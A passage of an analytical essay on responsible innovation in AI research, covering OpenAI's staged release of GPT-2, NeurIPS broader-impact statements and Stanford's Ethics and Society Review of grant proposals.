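There are two documented links between responsible innovation research and the staged release. Brundage, who trained with the leading American scholars of anticipatory governance, co-wrote the announcement and was the second author of OpenAI's main report on the release. The 2017 misuse workshop, which he counts among his RRI-inspired methods, had identified machine-written text as a danger. Two OpenAI employees, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the report that followed the workshop, so its warnings could have reached the company without Brundage.

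OpenAI called the February decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. In the announcement, it also compared AI with biotechnology and cybersecurity, fields that had long debated what to publish. OpenAI had already predicted in its April 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Neither the announcement nor the August update presents the decision as an application of RRI.

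Brundage's committee approved his thesis in April 2018, ten months before the GPT-2 announcement, and he added the passages on GPT-2 before receiving his degree in December 2019. His 2015 proposal listed three questions for AI researchers, none about publication. The finished thesis adds a fourth, on how to prevent malicious uses and how developers can cooperate to publish responsibly. His work on misuse and at OpenAI therefore changed his account of RRI at least as clearly as RRI changed OpenAI's decision.

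RRI seems to have contributed Brundage himself and part of the preparation for the staged release, while its four dimensions seem to be a way of describing the decision in hindsight. OpenAI came closest to meeting the anticipation dimension. It was also responsive in a limited way, since it made each release depend on what it had learned. Inclusion was limited to invited experts and other laboratories. Brundage had warned that his methods could help a small group entrench its power if only that group used them.

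### Stages of access

By 2026 developers more often stage a release by widening access to a model than by publishing successively larger versions of it. A company typically lets its own staff and selected testers, sometimes including government evaluators, use a new model first, then opens it to chosen customers and finally to the public. Most people use the model on the company's computers, so the company can watch for misuse and block users, which it cannot do once it has published the model itself. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing it, but someone leaked the model 12 days after the hosted version opened. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives this example and notes that no standard timetable exists, although serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or even years. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation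 Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. The developer still usually makes that choice, so testers who publish unflattering results may fear losing access to the next model.

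## Impact statements at NeurIPS and ethics review at Stanford

OpenAI voluntarily studied how people might misuse GPT-2 before releasing it. In 2020 two institutions began requiring AI researchers to anticipate the effects of their work. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest AI conferences, told authors to add a statement of "broader impact" to their papers. Stanford University made some AI grants conditional on discussing the project's risks with an expert panel. NeurIPS authors wrote their statements at the end of their research, while Stanford applicants wrote theirs before starting, so comparing the two gives a rough test of whether timing matters.

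### A proposal for peer reviewers

The idea of an impact statement in computing papers owes much to a March 2018 blog post by members of the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox et al., 2021) compared computing to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. Computer scientists already made claims about society whenever they promised benefits in a paper or grant application. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist that authors also examine the harms and support their claims with evidence.

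One of their examples is a proposal for robots that care for older people at home. The applicants would normally mention lower costs and less repetitive work. Under the new rule, they would also have to discuss the effect on the jobs of more than a million home health workers in the United States, and either argue that the project would still do more good than harm or explain what further research or policy would be needed for it to do so.

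Hecht and colleagues expected the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology, so they asked authors to discuss only "reasonable" impacts, and suggested that they at least address any relevant harm that the press had covered widely. The group wanted reviewers to be very critical of requests for public money to fund projects that seemed likely to do more harm than good. Conferences should still publish finished papers on such projects, they thought, but universities should consider a researcher's record of choosing harmful projects when deciding on jobs and promotion, as they do with plagiarism. They expected some authors to write stock phrases, but thought even these would be better than silence.

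### One year of compulsory statements

NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea for its 2020 conference. Authors had to discuss the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work, "both positive and negative", in a section that did not count towards the page limit. Those with very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply.

The organisers gave little guidance, and some of it was confusing. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. If reviewers flagged a paper for ethical concerns and its technical reviews were strong, the organisers sent it to a group of ethics advisers. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven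 on condition that their authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

The 2021 organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist on responsible research after surveying authors, who wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist covers topics such as reproducibility and includes a question on whether the authors have discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors can put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counts towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors can also use for other content.

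### What the authors wrote

The single year of compulsory statements left researchers a large body of text to study. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and measured them, mostly by computer. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300, stopping there because further statements added little that was new. They used thematic analysis, in which researchers build categories from the text instead of starting with a fixed list. One of them sorted passages into themes, and all three met regularly to check the sorting.

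The average statement had 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest had 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues classed 185 papers, or 10 percent, as having opted out. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and judged the shorter ones by hand, so the figure depends partly on how they treated 74 ambiguous cases. About a quarter of theory papers opted out, compared with 2 percent of application papers.

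The longest statement was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It dealt with misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. The authors also included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. OpenAI had therefore been working on these questions before NeurIPS required a statement, so the rule may have added little to what it would have published.

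Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors often wrote about technical qualities, such as speed and accuracy, without explaining how they might affect people. The table lists some of the most and least common themes, and a statement could include several.

| Theme | Share of the 300 statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Cheaper parcel delivery by drones |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Genetic risk scores that work better for people of European ancestry |
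| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Safer self-driving cars |
| Privacy | 19% | Identifying people from their patterns of activity |
| Environment | 10% | Energy used in running a method |
| Work and employment | 6% | Automated calls in place of community health workers |
| Media | 6% | Manipulated images that spread false news |

The example about health workers shows what a useful statement could look like. The authors pointed out that because their algorithm could plan for thousands of cases at a time, it might encourage health services to replace workers' visits with automated calls or texts. Other authors were much less specific. Some wrote only that harm would depend on how people used the method. One group warned that failures in its system for cleaning up images could lead to "biases" in other software, but did not explain whether it meant statistical errors or discrimination against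 people.

Many authors preferred to discuss benefits. Some left out harms or declared that there were none, and others added a short warning at the end. One paper ended its list of benefits by noting that its method, like any of its type, could have military uses. Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the imbalance by counting synonyms, and found that the average statement had 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". They call this measure crude because someone who mentions a medical application probably means it as a benefit, even without using a positive word.

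In 193 of the 300 sampled statements (64 percent), the authors mentioned who might be affected. Often they named only a field, such as healthcare, though a few named a group, such as people who have lost language abilities. Only 31 authors or teams wrote about when the effects might occur, and they rarely did more than distinguish immediate effects from later ones. In 72 statements, the authors said who should act on a problem, for example companies, policymakers or other researchers.

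### How much effort the statements took

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the 2020 conference. The great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Sixteen percent of respondents had asked someone else for help. Respondents described the task as a burden and did not know how reviewers would judge the result, though some supporters of the rule said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part. The figures are rough because the sample is small, but they are consistent with the short statements.

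Ashurst and colleagues blame weak incentives. Nobody set a standard of quality, so authors facing a deadline had little reason to write more than a paragraph. Companies may also prefer their staff to mention only minor risks, and 32 percent of the papers had authors from both universities and industry. Prunkl and colleagues add that computer scientists seldom have training in predicting social effects, which is difficult even for specialists. Reviewers usually lack this training too.

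It is harder to say whether the statements changed any research. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had probably written them late in their projects, partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when much of the work was well advanced. They suggested interviewing authors and comparing later statements with later research. The organisers dropped the separate section after one year, which made the comparison much harder and meant that nobody could find out whether authors who knew about the rule in advance would have started their statements earlier.

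### Review before the money at Stanford

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in spring 2020 as a pilot for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021, *ESR*) designed and ran it to cover harms that American research ethics boards leave out. These boards protect the people who take part in a study. If a researcher trains an algorithm without experimenting on anyone, a board may decline to review it, however much damage the algorithm could do later. The two university committees that saw no problem with the British balloon test had also considered only whether the study protected its participants.

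The process had five steps:

1. Applicants attached a statement of a page or more to their grant proposal. They described the main risks to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explained how their design would follow them.
2. HAI judged the proposals on their merits and sent those it wanted to fund to the review panel. Its members came from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy, history and sociology.
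3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They wrote comments and rated their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel met to discuss the most difficult cases.
4. The panel either cleared the project or asked the researchers to respond. Some exchanges continued by email or in a meeting until the panel was satisfied.
5. The panel sent HAI its recommendation. HAI kept the final decision and released the money only when the process was complete.

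The organisers began to require the second half of the statement, a plan for dealing with the risks, because early applicants had named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

One large project involved AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers, much as Hecht and colleagues had wanted reviewers to ask about home care workers. The researchers agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. The panel also worried that software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would concentrate on those who were easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer pupils, who drop out more often. The team said preventing this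 was one of its research goals and promised to work with experts on fairness in education. The system did not yet exist, but these promises were specific enough to check later.

### How many projects changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their research. Among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67 percent.

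The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Four of the sixteen researchers interviewed could name a concrete change they had made. One team had planned to study well-being in buildings and was considering making privacy its main research question instead. Another changed how it worked with local experts. Six more interviewees expected the review to influence projects that had barely started. Five said it had changed nothing, and the last said it could have changed the project, but the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

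These are the researchers' own reports, and the study had no comparison group. Some people had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review, so they may have been more willing than most to change their plans. The organisers did have outsiders conduct the interviews. The panel's comments also provide some evidence that does not depend on researchers' memories. In 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned, but it suggested ways of reducing risks much less often. Several researchers complained that they had learned of more problems but not how serious these were or whether the benefits outweighed them.

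### Is it the money or the conversation?

Bernstein and colleagues give three reasons for attaching the review to a grant. First, at that stage researchers can still change the data, the methods or the people involved. Second, researchers seldom need something from their university at other times. Third, everyone who wants the grant has to take part, including people who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion.

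The interview with the researcher who had already collected the data directly supports the first reason to some extent. The survey supports the third, since 37 percent of the researchers whom the panel had cleared without further questions said they would go through the process again only if they had to. Only one interviewee mentioned the NeurIPS rule as earlier experience of a structured ethics review.

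However, a funding condition is not enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Owen and Nicola Goldberg, published in 2010, in which EPSRC required applicants for nanoscience grants to list risks. As at Stanford, this happened early, as part of applying for funding. Very few applicants discussed environmental effects, and none discussed future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

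The comparison suggests that much of Stanford's advantage came from the panel. One Stanford engineer described the team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology so that it wouldn't embarrass itself in front of the reviewers. Many NeurIPS authors spent nearly as long on their statements, but most could not expect a reply. The British balloon team, like the Stanford applicants, had to satisfy a panel.

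Late review can also have consequences when somebody uses it to make a decision. The NeurIPS advisers stopped four papers and obtained changes to others, a clearer effect than the impact statements had on their own. But their review mainly affected publication. A conference can refuse a paper, but it cannot undo the work once researchers have built a system or collected data without people's consent.

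The NeurIPS rule had a wider reach than the Stanford review. It applied to authors from companies as well as universities, and 13 percent of the accepted papers had at least one author from Google. The Stanford panel covered applicants to certain grants at one university, and a researcher who disliked its advice could look for money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues cite this option in response to the charge that the review threatens academic freedom, but it also makes the funding condition weakest for well-funded research. Most of the researchers they interviewed thought the panel should be able to reject an especially harmful project, but some engineers feared that speculation about harm could block important questions.

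### Where the designers found their ideas

Neither scheme seems to have come from responsible innovation. Hecht and colleagues took their model from the US National Science Foundation, which already required a "Broader Impacts" section in grant proposals. They cite no work on RRI, technology assessment or anticipatory governance, and the NeurIPS rule does not mention any of these. Bernstein and colleagues name research ethics boards, the Belmont Report and an ethics review programme at Microsoft as their sources. They do cite a survey of computer ethics co-written by the RRI scholar Bernd Stahl, but for its discussion of consent and anonymity.

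Scholars who studied the NeurIPS statements later connected them to responsible innovation. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite von Schomberg and Guston and treat impact statements as a form of anticipatory governance. Prunkl and colleagues list four possible benefits (anticipation, action, reflection and coordination) and say that these "closely resemble" EPSRC's AREA framework. Several of them had also written an unofficial guide for NeurIPS authors that the conference linked to. The guide is a documented link between people who knew the British framework and the authors who had to follow the rule, but it does not show that the framework influenced the rule.

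The resemblance to responsible research and innovation is also incomplete. Both schemes required researchers to anticipate the effects of their work, and Stanford's gave them a chance to change course, but neither included the public. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation of the Stanford process, and NeurIPS did not require authors to consult the people they described.

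### After the first year

Other conferences adopted milder versions of the idea. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) notes that CVPR, a major computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS ethics guidelines in 2022 and "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences. The NeurIPS checklist for 2025 still included a question about positive and negative effects on society. The International Conference on Machine Learning made impact statements compulsory in 2024, but it provides a standard sentence for authors who see nothing that needs highlighting. Hecht and colleagues had expected authors to write such sentences themselves.

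The Stanford review has lasted longer in its original form. In a letter to the National Science Foundation in November 2024, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. At researchers' request, its organisers had replaced the first year's brief instructions with a template that includes common risks and questions. Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent, the worsening of existing inequalities in 60 percent and the exclusion of affected communities in 26 percent.

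The letter describes one case in detail but does not update the survey of how many projects changed. In this case, a team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples in the template that others could use it to design poisons. The panel considered the team's first safeguards too weak. The researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for more advice. The panel then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

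In the letter, the Stanford group also suggested that the foundation ask applicants to describe possible harms in the section where they already have to describe how their work could benefit society, and that it recruit reviewers who can judge those harms. In 2018, Hecht and colleagues had asked reviewers to insist that possible harms be described.
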